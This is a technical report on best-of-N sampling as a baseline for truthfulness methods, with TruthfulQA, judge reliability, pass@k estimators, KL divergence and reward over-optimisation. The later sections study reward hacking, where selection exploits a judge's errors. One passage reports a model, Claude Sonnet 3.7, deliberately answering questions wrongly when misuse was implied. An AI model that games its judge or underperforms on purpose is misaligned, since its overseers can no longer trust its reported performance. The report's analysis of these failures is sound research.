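# Best-of-N sampling as a baseline for truthfulness gains in language models

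## Truthfulness scores, judges and picking one answer from several

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers out of a language model without changing the model. The model answers the same question N times, a judge scores each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The judge can be a person, a second model or a small program.

People who want more truthful models usually retrain the model or alter its internal computations while it writes, then report how much the share of truthful answers rose. Best-of-N is a useful baseline for such reports. If the original model already gives a true answer on some of its tries, a judge may be able to pick that answer out, which would produce part of the reported gain without changing the model.

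### Why repeated answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. An unlikely early draw, such as "No" when "Yes" was the most probable token, can change the rest of the answer, so two runs on the same question often produce different claims.

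The number T is the temperature. At T = 1, the model's probabilities stay as they were after training. If the next token can be only one of two, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, then T = 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and T = 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer on every run, so best-of-N needs a temperature above zero. If the temperature is too low, the candidates repeat each other, and if it is too high, they become nonsense.

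### The procedure on one question

For each question, best-of-N takes three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base model, meaning the model before anyone applies the method under test.
2. Give each answer to the selection judge, which assigns it a score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

Some papers call this rejection sampling.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, introduced what became the standard truthfulness test for language models. One of its questions is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Suppose N is 4 and a model returns these answers:

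| Candidate answer | Truth score | Informativeness score |
|---|---|---|
| "You smash a mirror." | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| "I have no comment." | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| "The mirror will shatter into a million pieces." | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck." | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The truth scores and the first two informativeness scores come from the guide that Lin and colleagues wrote for human graders. The two informativeness scores of 1.0 apply the guide's label for a full answer. A selection judge that uses only the truth score would return one of the two useless answers, because the sensible answer about the shattered mirror loses a tenth of a point for exaggerating about a million pieces. A judge that multiplies the two scores would return the sensible answer, which gets 0.9 against 0.1 for the runner-up.

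Using the model's own confidence to select an answer takes almost no extra compute. Lin and colleagues tested this in an appendix by drawing 20 answers at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-3 models and keeping the one with the highest log-probability per token. Larger models were still less truthful than smaller ones, as they had been under greedy decoding. That fits the design of the test, which targets falsehoods that people often repeat. The largest GPT-3 gave the seven-years answer under greedy decoding, so there is no reason to expect a rule that favours likely text to avoid it.

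### Truthfulness, informativeness and honesty

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. Refusals, "I don't know" and true but irrelevant remarks all count as truthful, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. Informativeness is a separate criterion, based on whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

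A model is honest if it says what it believes, so it can honestly repeat a misconception it absorbed from its training text. A model can also know the right answer and give a wrong one. Anthropic describes such a case on its Alignment Science Blog, where its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the prompt implied that the user meant to misuse the answer. TruthfulQA cannot separate these two kinds of wrong answer. Lin and colleagues conceded that, given the interpretability research of the time, it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "really" knows something. A higher TruthfulQA score is evidence of more truthful answers, but a claim about honesty needs other evidence.

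### What TruthfulQA measures

The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Most are a single sentence, and the median length is nine words. Each is meant to elicit what Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood, a false statement that training on human text makes likely. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly over several random samples, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. Best-of-N can help only when at least one of the sampled answers is true, and the filter kept questions that GPT-3 never answered correctly as well as those it sometimes did.

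In 2021, the best GPT-3 setting was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for the human baseline, a single participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. GPT-3's answers were both true and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for the participant.

Researchers report truthfulness and informativeness together because a model can score as truthful by declining to answer. When a prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, 58% of its answers were truthful, but only 21% were both true and informative. Under the default prompt, the same model was truthful on 20.4% of questions, and 18.2% of its answers were both true and informative. The cautious prompt therefore raised truthfulness by nearly 38 points but true and informative answers by only about 3, so most of the improvement came from the model declining to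 answer.

Many later papers multiply the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative answers instead of counting the answers that are both. This can overstate a cautious model's score. For GPT-3 with the cautious prompt, the product is 58.1% × 63.3%, or about 37% (this report's calculation), while the actual count was 21.4%. The two figures agree when truthfulness and informativeness are independent across answers, but they clearly aren't independent for a model that often says "no comment".

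### Who does the grading

Graders in the original study did not know which model had written an answer. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", each with a fixed score, and counted an answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5. Lin and colleagues still estimated that careful readers would disagree with their verdicts on 2–6% of questions, which makes very small differences between models hard to interpret.

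Because human grading is slow, TruthfulQA also introduced GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 22,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a true-or-false label. It agreed with human verdicts on 90–96% of answers from model families that it had not seen in training. Those figures describe only the largest model in each family, and they overstate how well the judge distinguishes true answers from false ones. On the largest GPT-3 with its default prompt, GPT-judge agreed with humans 96% of the time, but labelling every answer false would have achieved 80%. Agreement fell to 80% on GPT-3's longer, blog-style answers. In a 2022 follow-up post, Evans, Lin and Hilton reported that the automatic scores overrated InstructGPT, a newer OpenAI model. InstructGPT hedged a lot, and hedging was correlated with truth in the judge's training data.

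The scoring judge produces the reported score, and the selection judge picks among the candidates. Papers sometimes use one model for both roles, and a later section covers the problems this causes.

GPT-judge itself is gone. OpenAI had taken down the underlying model by February 2024, according to the page for AllenAI's *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, one of a pair of open replacements built on Meta's Llama 2. Current papers have gone different ways:

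- Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use the AllenAI pair.
- Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, use two fine-tuned GPT-based evaluators.
- *TruthFlow* (2025) skips the training and prompts GPT-4 with the benchmark's reference answers.

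Prompted judges also make errors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) checks GPT-4o against one human annotator on 50 responses from another dataset, DolusChat. The two agreed on 86% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 94%.

Truthfulness scores for the same model can therefore differ between papers. Before any steering, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, answered 50.6% of questions truthfully in tests by Skifstad and colleagues and 70% in tests by Pham and colleagues. Its informativeness was 96% in the first paper and 55% in the second, calculated from the reported product of truthfulness and informativeness. The two papers used different judges and different questions. Pham and colleagues used only 81 questions, some of them to build their method. Their percentages move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of about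 40 questions. A gain over the base model or over a best-of-N baseline is meaningful only if the comparison uses the same prompts, questions and judge.

### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

The strongest models no longer do badly on TruthfulQA, and the 2021 pattern of bigger models doing worse has gone. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team wrote in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models overall, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to a human baseline on a revised version of the test. The team acknowledged that the score depends on background knowledge as well as on what they call a truthful orientation. Smaller open models still have plenty of room to improve. Skifstad and colleagues give their main results for models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which are truthful on 47% to 57% of questions when unmodified.

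The revision was prompted by a flaw in the multiple-choice format, which pairs one correct answer with several incorrect ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was often the correct answer. The TruthfulQA team replaced the format with a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer. They doubted that models had exploited the flaw much, since nearly all models scored better on the new version, where the trick is unavailable.

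Surface features also help identify the correct answers in the new version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, where guessing would give 50%. Negation contributed most to this result, which is partly legitimate because the right answer to a question that invites a misconception often starts with "No". Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced these cues and released the remaining 476 as a cleaner subset.

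Best-of-N selects from answers that the model writes itself, so a shortcut in the multiple-choice version does not directly inflate its score. But it could plausibly do so indirectly, because GPT-judge was trained partly on the benchmark's own reference answers and could have learned to give high scores to answers that sound like debunkings, whether or not they are correct. Best-of-N would then favour those answers.

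Two other complaints apply to every version of TruthfulQA. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and such exposure tended to inflate accuracy across the 12 benchmarks they audited. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

### The methods that selection has to match

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, which changes its weights, the numbers learned in training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write answers like the examples that trainers supply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward is often based on human rankings, as it was for InstructGPT. Evans and colleagues credit fine-tuning for large gains on TruthfulQA, but OpenAI's WebGPT,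 a GPT-3 that could search the web, also generated several answers and returned the one that a trained reward model scored highest. The largest WebGPT used about 3,700 times as much computation per answer as the smallest, while the matching increase for GPT-3 is about 230 times. The remaining factor of 16 (own arithmetic) presumably reflects the larger number of samples, so the largest WebGPT's score combines the effects of training, web access and best-of-N.

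Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It alters the activations, the numbers each layer passes on as the model processes text. A researcher averages the activations over examples that show the wanted behaviour and over examples that do not, then subtracts the second average from the first to get a steering vector d. While the model writes, software adds αd to its activations, where α sets the strength. The method takes little compute, but strong steering can make the model worse in other ways. In tests by Skifstad and colleagues, a steering method called Activation Addition raised Gemma-2-2B's truthfulness from 50.6% to 67.9%. Informativeness fell from 96.1% to 86.8%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 51.9% to 35.3%.

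Papers on both kinds of method usually compare the changed model with the base model answering once. That comparison shows that the method helped, but not how much of the gain could have come from sampling several answers from the base model and having a decent judge pick one.

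## How picking the best of N answers raises a truthfulness score

The gain from best-of-N depends on how often the base model answers each question truthfully and on how well the judge separates true answers from false ones. Worked figures below without a source were calculated for this report.

### With a perfect judge

Suppose the base model answers a question truthfully with probability p, and the N answers are independent draws. A perfect judge fails only when there is nothing true to pick. One answer is false with probability 1 − p and all N are false with probability (1 − p)^N, so best-of-N returns a true answer with probability

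1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer independently has a 40% chance of being true (p = 0.4), the chance that at least one is true is 64% with two answers, 87% with four and 98% with eight. An extra answer helps only if every earlier one was false, so each adds less than the one before. The second adds 24 percentage points, the third about 14 and the fourth about 9.

Programmers call this quantity pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code. They drew 200 programs for each problem and used them to estimate the chance that at least one of k programs would pass the problem's unit tests. They noted that pass@k is the score of the best of k samples when an oracle who knows the tests picks it. For a truthfulness question, the oracle would be someone who already has the right answer,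 so pass@k is a ceiling for best-of-N that a real system should not be expected to reach.

A weak selection rule can score far below the best result possible from the same samples. In "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, an oracle that picks a correct sample whenever there is one raised this to 77.5%. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token raised it to 44.5%, which is about a sixth of the available gain.

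### Why the average hides so much

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies to a single question, so it can't be used on a benchmark's mean score. For example, two models might both be truthful 40% of the time. The first has p = 0.4 on every question, so a perfect judge with N = 4 raises its score to 87%. The second has p = 0.8 on half the questions and p = 0 on the rest. With the same judge and N = 4, it scores 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.8%, on the first half and 0% on the second. Its mean is 49.9%, and no value of N can raise it above 50%.

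If each answer to a question independently has probability p of being truthful, a perfect judge choosing among N answers finds a truthful one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N above 1, this function is concave in p, rising steeply from zero and then flattening. Its average over questions with different values of p is therefore lower than its value at the average p, so for a given average, uneven difficulty can only reduce the gain from a perfect judge.

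A real model's chance of success varies widely from problem to problem. Codex with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. If its chance had been 28.8% on every problem, four samples would have been enough to solve 74% of them. Chen and colleagues show three of the problems, on which the model's success rates per sample were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the model is almost certain to solve the first two but has about a 39% chance of solving the third.

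Uneven difficulty can reverse a ranking as the number of samples grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a constructed example with two sets of three problems. The success rates are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first set, and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 in the second. With one sample, the first set leads by 53% to 13%. The paper puts the crossing at roughly 20 samples, but by the formula the second set already leads at 11, by 69% to 67%. The first set stays at about two-thirds because its hardest problem is almost never solved.

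The base model's score on TruthfulQA is not enough to predict how well best-of-N would do. That requires sampling each question repeatedly to see how p varies across questions, particularly how many have a p at or near zero. The share of such questions limits coverage, regardless of which judge picks the answer.

### With a judge that makes mistakes

We can replace the perfect judge with one that answers only yes or no. It accepts a fraction *a* of true answers and a fraction *b* of false ones. Best-of-N returns a random accepted answer, or a random one of the N answers if the judge accepts none. This is ordinary best-of-N with two possible scores and random tie-breaking.

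Let a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p = 0.4. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A fresh answer is true and accepted with probability pa = 0.36, and false and accepted with probability (1 − p)b = 0.12. The judge therefore accepts any one answer with probability A = 0.48 and rejects it with probability R = 0.52.
2. Among accepted answers, a share pa/A = 0.36/0.48 = 75% are true. Among rejected ones, the share is p(1 − a)/R = 0.04/0.52, or about 8%.
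3. The judge accepts at least one of N answers with probability 1 − R^N. The returned answer then has a 75% chance of being true, and otherwise an 8% chance.

Putting these together:

accuracy(N) = (1 − R^N) · pa/A + R^N · p(1 − a)/R

At N = 1 the accuracy is 40%, the same as without selection, because there is only one answer to choose from. At N = 4, R^N is 0.073 and the accuracy is 70%. As N grows, R^N approaches zero and the accuracy levels off at pa/A, or 75%.

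| Answers drawn | Perfect judge, p = 0.4 throughout | Perfect judge, p = 0.8 or 0 | Imperfect judge, p = 0.4 throughout | Imperfect judge, p = 0.8 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 57% | 46% |
| 4 | 87% | 49.9% | 70% | 47% |
| 8 | 98% | 50% | 75% | 47% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% | 75% | 47% |

The plateau is easier to understand as odds. Before selection, the odds of a true answer are p/(1 − p), here 2 to 3. Acceptance multiplies them by a/b, here 4.5, which gives 3 to 1. Only the ratio a/b matters in the limit, and the two kinds of error have very different effects on the plateau. If the judge accepted every true answer and b stayed at 0.2, the plateau would rise from 75% to just 77%. Halving b to 0.1 instead would raise it to 86%. More sampling makes up for wrongly rejected true answers by producing others, but it doesn't correct for false answers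 that the judge accepts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same argument for code, where unit tests serve as the judge. They sampled programs from 2024-era and older models, kept the ones that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and ran those on a much more thorough set. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. If a strong model's accuracy on a single try is higher than a weak model's accuracy among its accepted answers, the weak model cannot match it, however many programs it samples. The same comparison applies to truthfulness. With the judge above, best-of-N on the base model cannot match a fine-tuned model that is truthful on 80% of such questions, even with a million samples.

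When tasks vary in difficulty, judge errors also make later acceptances less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two types of programming task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests that act as the judge accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Sampling stops at the first accepted program, which gives the same plateau as choosing at random among accepted ones. The first rejection raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%, because most easy tasks already have an accepted program. As a result, 84% of programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, against 58% of those accepted on the second (own calculation from their values). Overall accuracy rises from 56% with a single attempt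 to a limit of 72%.

All this assumes that accepted answers are equally likely to be picked. A judge with finer scores could do better by ranking true answers above the false ones it also accepts. It could also do worse by giving its highest scores to false answers, in which case accuracy rises with N and then falls, an effect known as over-optimisation.

### Estimating the curve from one batch of samples

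Nobody knows p for a real question, so it has to be estimated. Drawing n answers, counting the c true ones, and putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, if p is 0.4 and an experimenter draws only four answers to estimate best-of-4, the true value is 87%, but the plug-in estimates average 74%. This happens because using c/n amounts to drawing from the pool with replacement, so the same false answer can count several times. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even with five times as many samples as k.

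Their unbiased estimator counts subsets instead. Out of n answers there are C(n, k) ways to choose k, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain no true answer. For each question, then,

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10 answers, of which c = 4 are true, there are 210 possible subsets of size k = 4. Of these, 15 contain no true answer, so the estimate is 93%. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased by summing over the binomial distribution of c. A shorter proof uses the fact that any k of the n answers are k independent draws from the model. Whether a subset contains a true answer, scored as 1 or 0, is therefore an unbiased estimate of pass@k. The estimator averages these scores over all subsets, so it is unbiased too. The benchmark's score is the mean of the estimates over questions, so it accounts for differences in difficulty.

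The samples must be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists this as one of the formula's two assumptions, along with n being reasonably large relative to k, and criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases in a single submission as n. Methods that deliberately diversify the candidates also break the independence assumption. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* acknowledges that its own search method does this, but says the bias should be small at the 200 samples it used.

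Pass@k describes only the perfect judge. For a judge that gives graded scores, the same reasoning leads to a counterpart (own derivation). Rank the n answers from the lowest judge score to the highest, and let t_i be 1 if the answer in position i is true and 0 if it is false. The answer in position i wins a subset of size N when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below it. This happens in C(i − 1, N − 1) subsets, so

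best-of-N accuracy ≈ Σ t_i · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N), summed from i = N to n

If several answers tie, each is given the average t of the tied group. A perfect judge ranks every true answer above every false one, and the sum then reduces to the pass@k formula.

Pass@N and best-of-N can diverge widely, as a small example shows. Suppose a judge scores five answers which, from lowest score to highest, are false, true, false, true, false. An answer picked at random is true 40% of the time. If two different answers are drawn, at least one is true 70% of the time (pass@2), but the one the judge scores higher is still true only 40% of the time (best-of-2), because the top-ranked answer is false and is picked in four of the ten possible pairs. At N = 4, pass@4 is 100% and best-of-4 falls to 20%.

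An experimenter who draws one batch of 64 answers per question can use it to estimate the best-of-N score for every N up to 64. The estimates get noisier as N approaches 64 because the subsets of N answers overlap more, and at N = 64 there is only one subset. This method also requires the scoring judge to mark all 64 answers, not just the winner.

### How far selection moves the model

Selection changes how often a user sees each possible answer, so best-of-N behaves like a new model with different output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the usual measure of how far those probabilities have moved:

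KL = the average of log[π_new(y) / π_base(y)] over answers y from the new model

Here π(y) is the probability that a model gives answer y. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If every answer the new model gives is twice as likely as under the base model, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Papers often use a simple expression for best-of-N. To derive it, replace each answer's judge score with its percentile u among the base model's answers. For the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's density is N·u^(N−1). That density is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer at percentile u. The logarithm of the highest of N uniform draws averages −1/N, so the average logarithm of the factor is

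log N + (N − 1)(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. It grows slowly because each doubling of N adds at most log 2.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the expression log N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper bound on the divergence. Its derivation treats percentiles as continuous, as if the model never gave the same answer twice. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-N can raise the better answer's probability from 50% to at most 100%, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, however large N is. At N = 4 the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the expression gives 0.64. At N = 64 the figures are 0.69 and 3.17.

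The expression is accurate when N times the probability of the returned answer is far below 1. This is typically true of long answers, which the model rarely repeats word for word. For short factual answers, the expression can become inaccurate at small N. Beirami and colleagues tried the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on Gemma 9B, an open Google model, and found the expression loose even at about 20 samples. The same is probably true of short answers to TruthfulQA questions, in which case the expression overstates how much best-of-N changes the model.

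### In what sense best-of-N is close to optimal

Fine-tuning and selection can both push a model towards answers that a judge prefers, and one way to compare them is by the win rate each achieves for a given amount of drift from the base model. The win rate is the chance that the new model's answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. Without ties, the win rate of best-of-N is N/(N + 1). If we draw N + 1 answers from the base model and set one aside as the fresh answer, each is equally likely to be the best. The one set aside therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins the rest of the time. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound when ties are possible.

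Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the highest win rate that any method could reach at each level of KL divergence. The optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where u is again the percentile and c sets the strength. Best-of-N multiplies it by N·u^(N−1), which is nearly as good. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal model wins about 67.6%, and it shrinks as N grows.

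Truthfulness scores are usually yes or no. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that with yes/no rewards, the win rate and the average reward are equivalent up to a constant factor. If selection raises the share of true answers from p to P, the win rate is 1/2 + (P − p)/2. The rise from 40% to 87% in the first example therefore corresponds to a win rate of 73.5%, with many ties.

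On a single question, best-of-N with a perfect yes/no judge and random tie-breaking is exactly optimal, meaning that no other method reaches the same P with less divergence from the original model (own derivation). It makes true answers more common as a group without changing the relative proportions among the true answers or among the false ones. Any other way of reaching the same P would also change those proportions, which adds divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.48 nats at N = 4 and never exceeds log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.

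Gui and colleagues treat the judge's ranking as the ground truth, so their result shows only that best-of-N is near-optimal at producing answers the judge ranks highly. Sriraman and Block allow for a judge that makes mistakes. They measure its error by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two typical base-model answers is better. They show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N still achieves an optimal win rate given that error.

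Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured performance by average true reward instead of win rate, and the judge's error by the squared difference between its scores and the true ones. There, best-of-N can fall short of the best possible method unless the base model covers good answers very well. The disagreement matters less for truthfulness than for tasks such as creative writing. Sriraman and Block point out that even in the earlier analysis, best-of-N is optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as long as N is well chosen. This condition applies in both papers because, when N is too large, the judge's errors dominate the choice of answer.

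### Why this makes a strong baseline

Best-of-N requires only the ability to sample from the model and score the answers, with no training or access to the model's weights or activations. Beirami and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which it traded off win rate against drift better than reinforcement learning did. Those experiments mostly used the upper bound for the drift, so if anything they understated best-of-N's performance.

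Best-of-N sampling has one main setting, N, but temperature also matters. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. A fair test therefore samples the base model's single answer at the best temperature for one sample, even if best-of-N uses a higher one. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain only makes up for the base model's poor temperature setting.

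Best-of-N also has the advantage of drifting little from the base model. It returns only text that the base model wrote, and no answer becomes more than N times as likely as before. Activation steering has no such guarantee, and MMLU scores fell in tests by Skifstad and colleagues. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. When Gui and colleagues compared training methods with best-of-N at similar win rates, some trained models gave answers nearly twice as long as before.

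Raising a reply's probability by up to a factor of N can still make a model's answers worse. Suppose a model replies "I have no comment" 5% of the time and the judge scores only truth, so this reply always ranks first. At N = 16, the model would give it 56% of the time. The KL divergence would be about 1 nat, which looks modest, but the answers would be much less informative. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the change is useful.

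Best-of-N sampling takes more compute per question than a fine-tuned model, because it needs N generations and usually N judge calls instead of a single generation.

### Majority voting needs no judge

Majority voting, or self-consistency, is a different baseline from best-of-N. It also samples many answers to one question, but it returns the most common one without needing a judge. It treats agreement as a sign of correctness, so it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

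As N grows, voting converges on the answer the model gives most often. On a yes/no question with p = 0.4, voting over five answers is right 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer, and more votes lower accuracy further. Best-of-5 with a perfect judge is right 92% of the time. On the uneven benchmark from before, with p = 0.8 on half the questions and 0 on the others, voting over five answers scores 47%, close to the 50% limit. Voting therefore does well where the model is already mostly right. It can also succeed with p below one half if the false answers are all different, since the true answer may still be the most common.

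For many of the mathematics problems in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), only a small share of the model's 10,000 samples were correct, so voting returned a wrong answer. Voting would probably work poorly on TruthfulQA too, since false answers that repeat the same common misconception will agree with each other. Open-ended answers are also hard to tally. Two true answers seldom match word for word, so someone must first decide which ones count as the same. Stroebl and colleagues list this difficulty among the method's known limits.

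### Training on the selected answers

The winners of best-of-N can also serve as training data. The trainer samples N answers to each of many prompts, keeps the best one and fine-tunes the model on it. The fine-tuned model then generates only one answer per prompt, which takes the normal amount of compute. Meta did this for Llama 2. Some papers call this rejection sampling too, so that term can mean either a way of answering or a way of making a training set. In this report, best-of-N means only the way of answering.

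In theory, a model that learned perfectly from enough best-of-N answers would reproduce the best-of-N distribution, but in practice training loses much of the improvement. Gui and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using dialogue and summarisation prompts and treating an existing reward model's scores as the ground truth. Plain fine-tuning on the best of eight answers improved only marginally on the original model. This method ignores the information in the other seven answers.

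Training on pairs of the best and worst answers was much more efficient. But the objective rewards a gap between the two probabilities, so training can make both answers less likely as long as the worse one drops further. The lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The paper's own method, BoNBoN, adds the plain fine-tuning objective to the paired one to keep the best answers likely. It came closer to real best-of-N than the alternatives, with little change in length.

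With the imperfect judge from the example above and N = 4, about 30% of the selected answers would be false, and fine-tuning on the selected answers would train the model to imitate those too. Sampling more answers per prompt would lower that share only to 25%.

Best-of-N is most informative as a baseline for this kind of training, because the training is designed to imitate it. If the fine-tuned model scores no higher than best-of-N on the base model with the same judge and the same N, the training has reduced the compute needed to get the benefit of selection, but there is no sign that it has improved truthfulness beyond what selection achieves.

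## When the judge is wrong, or also marks the result

The imperfect judge in the worked example above makes random errors, so extra samples raise accuracy only to a plateau of 75%. In practice, judges tend to misjudge particular kinds of answer. Best-of-N then selects the ones they overrate, and accuracy can fall as N grows. A judge can also score answers on something other than truth, such as agreement with the user. If the same judge picks and marks the answers, the reported score rises more than accuracy does. As before, I calculated any worked figures that have no source.

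### Selection finds the judge's errors

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are true, and the judge ranks every true answer above almost every false one. The exception is a rare type of false answer, 1% of the total, that gets the top score. It might be a confident debunking of something that is in fact true. Best-of-N returns a true answer if none of these traps is among the N, unless all N are ordinary false answers:

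accuracy(N) = 0.99^N − 0.59^N

Accuracy rises from 40% with one answer to 84% at N = 4 and 91% at N = 8, then falls to 85% at N = 16 and 53% at N = 64. From N = 92 onward, selection is less accurate than taking a single answer. Yet in an ordinary test that pairs a random true answer with a random false one, this judge scores the true answer higher 98% of the time.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, as the regime where raising the judge's score strictly lowers the true reward.

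Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the labels, selected answers by proxy score and recorded the winners' gold scores.

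The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, best-of-N followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the gain declines slowly as samples are added. If the peak came at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, the gain would reach zero at 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

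Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also led to over-optimisation, so the same judge errors can affect both fine-tuned models and best-of-N.

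Simple noise would not produce this decline. If the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of the quality divided by the variance of the score. More selection therefore never lowers the expected quality, and if the quality and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or the proxies' errors depended on the answer, as they do in the trap example.

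One defence is to combine several judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open models and groups of five proxies. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the training labels, because human annotators often disagree that much. Taking the lowest of the five scores prevented over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, and so did subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy, since one proxy that badly overrates an answer can pull up the average. The five proxies were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. If that data had taught all five to accept the same misconception, even the lowest score would have been too high.

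### How much damage a large N can do

Huang and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Their theorem covers one question at a time, with independent samples and rewards in a fixed range, here 0 to 1. The judge's average squared error over answers from the base model is ε². The theorem compares best-of-N with a reference model that gives good answers. The number C measures coverage: for an average answer from the reference model, it is the factor by which that model makes the answer more likely than the base model does. Leaving out constants, and for N large enough relative to C, best-of-N falls short of the reference by at most

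C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

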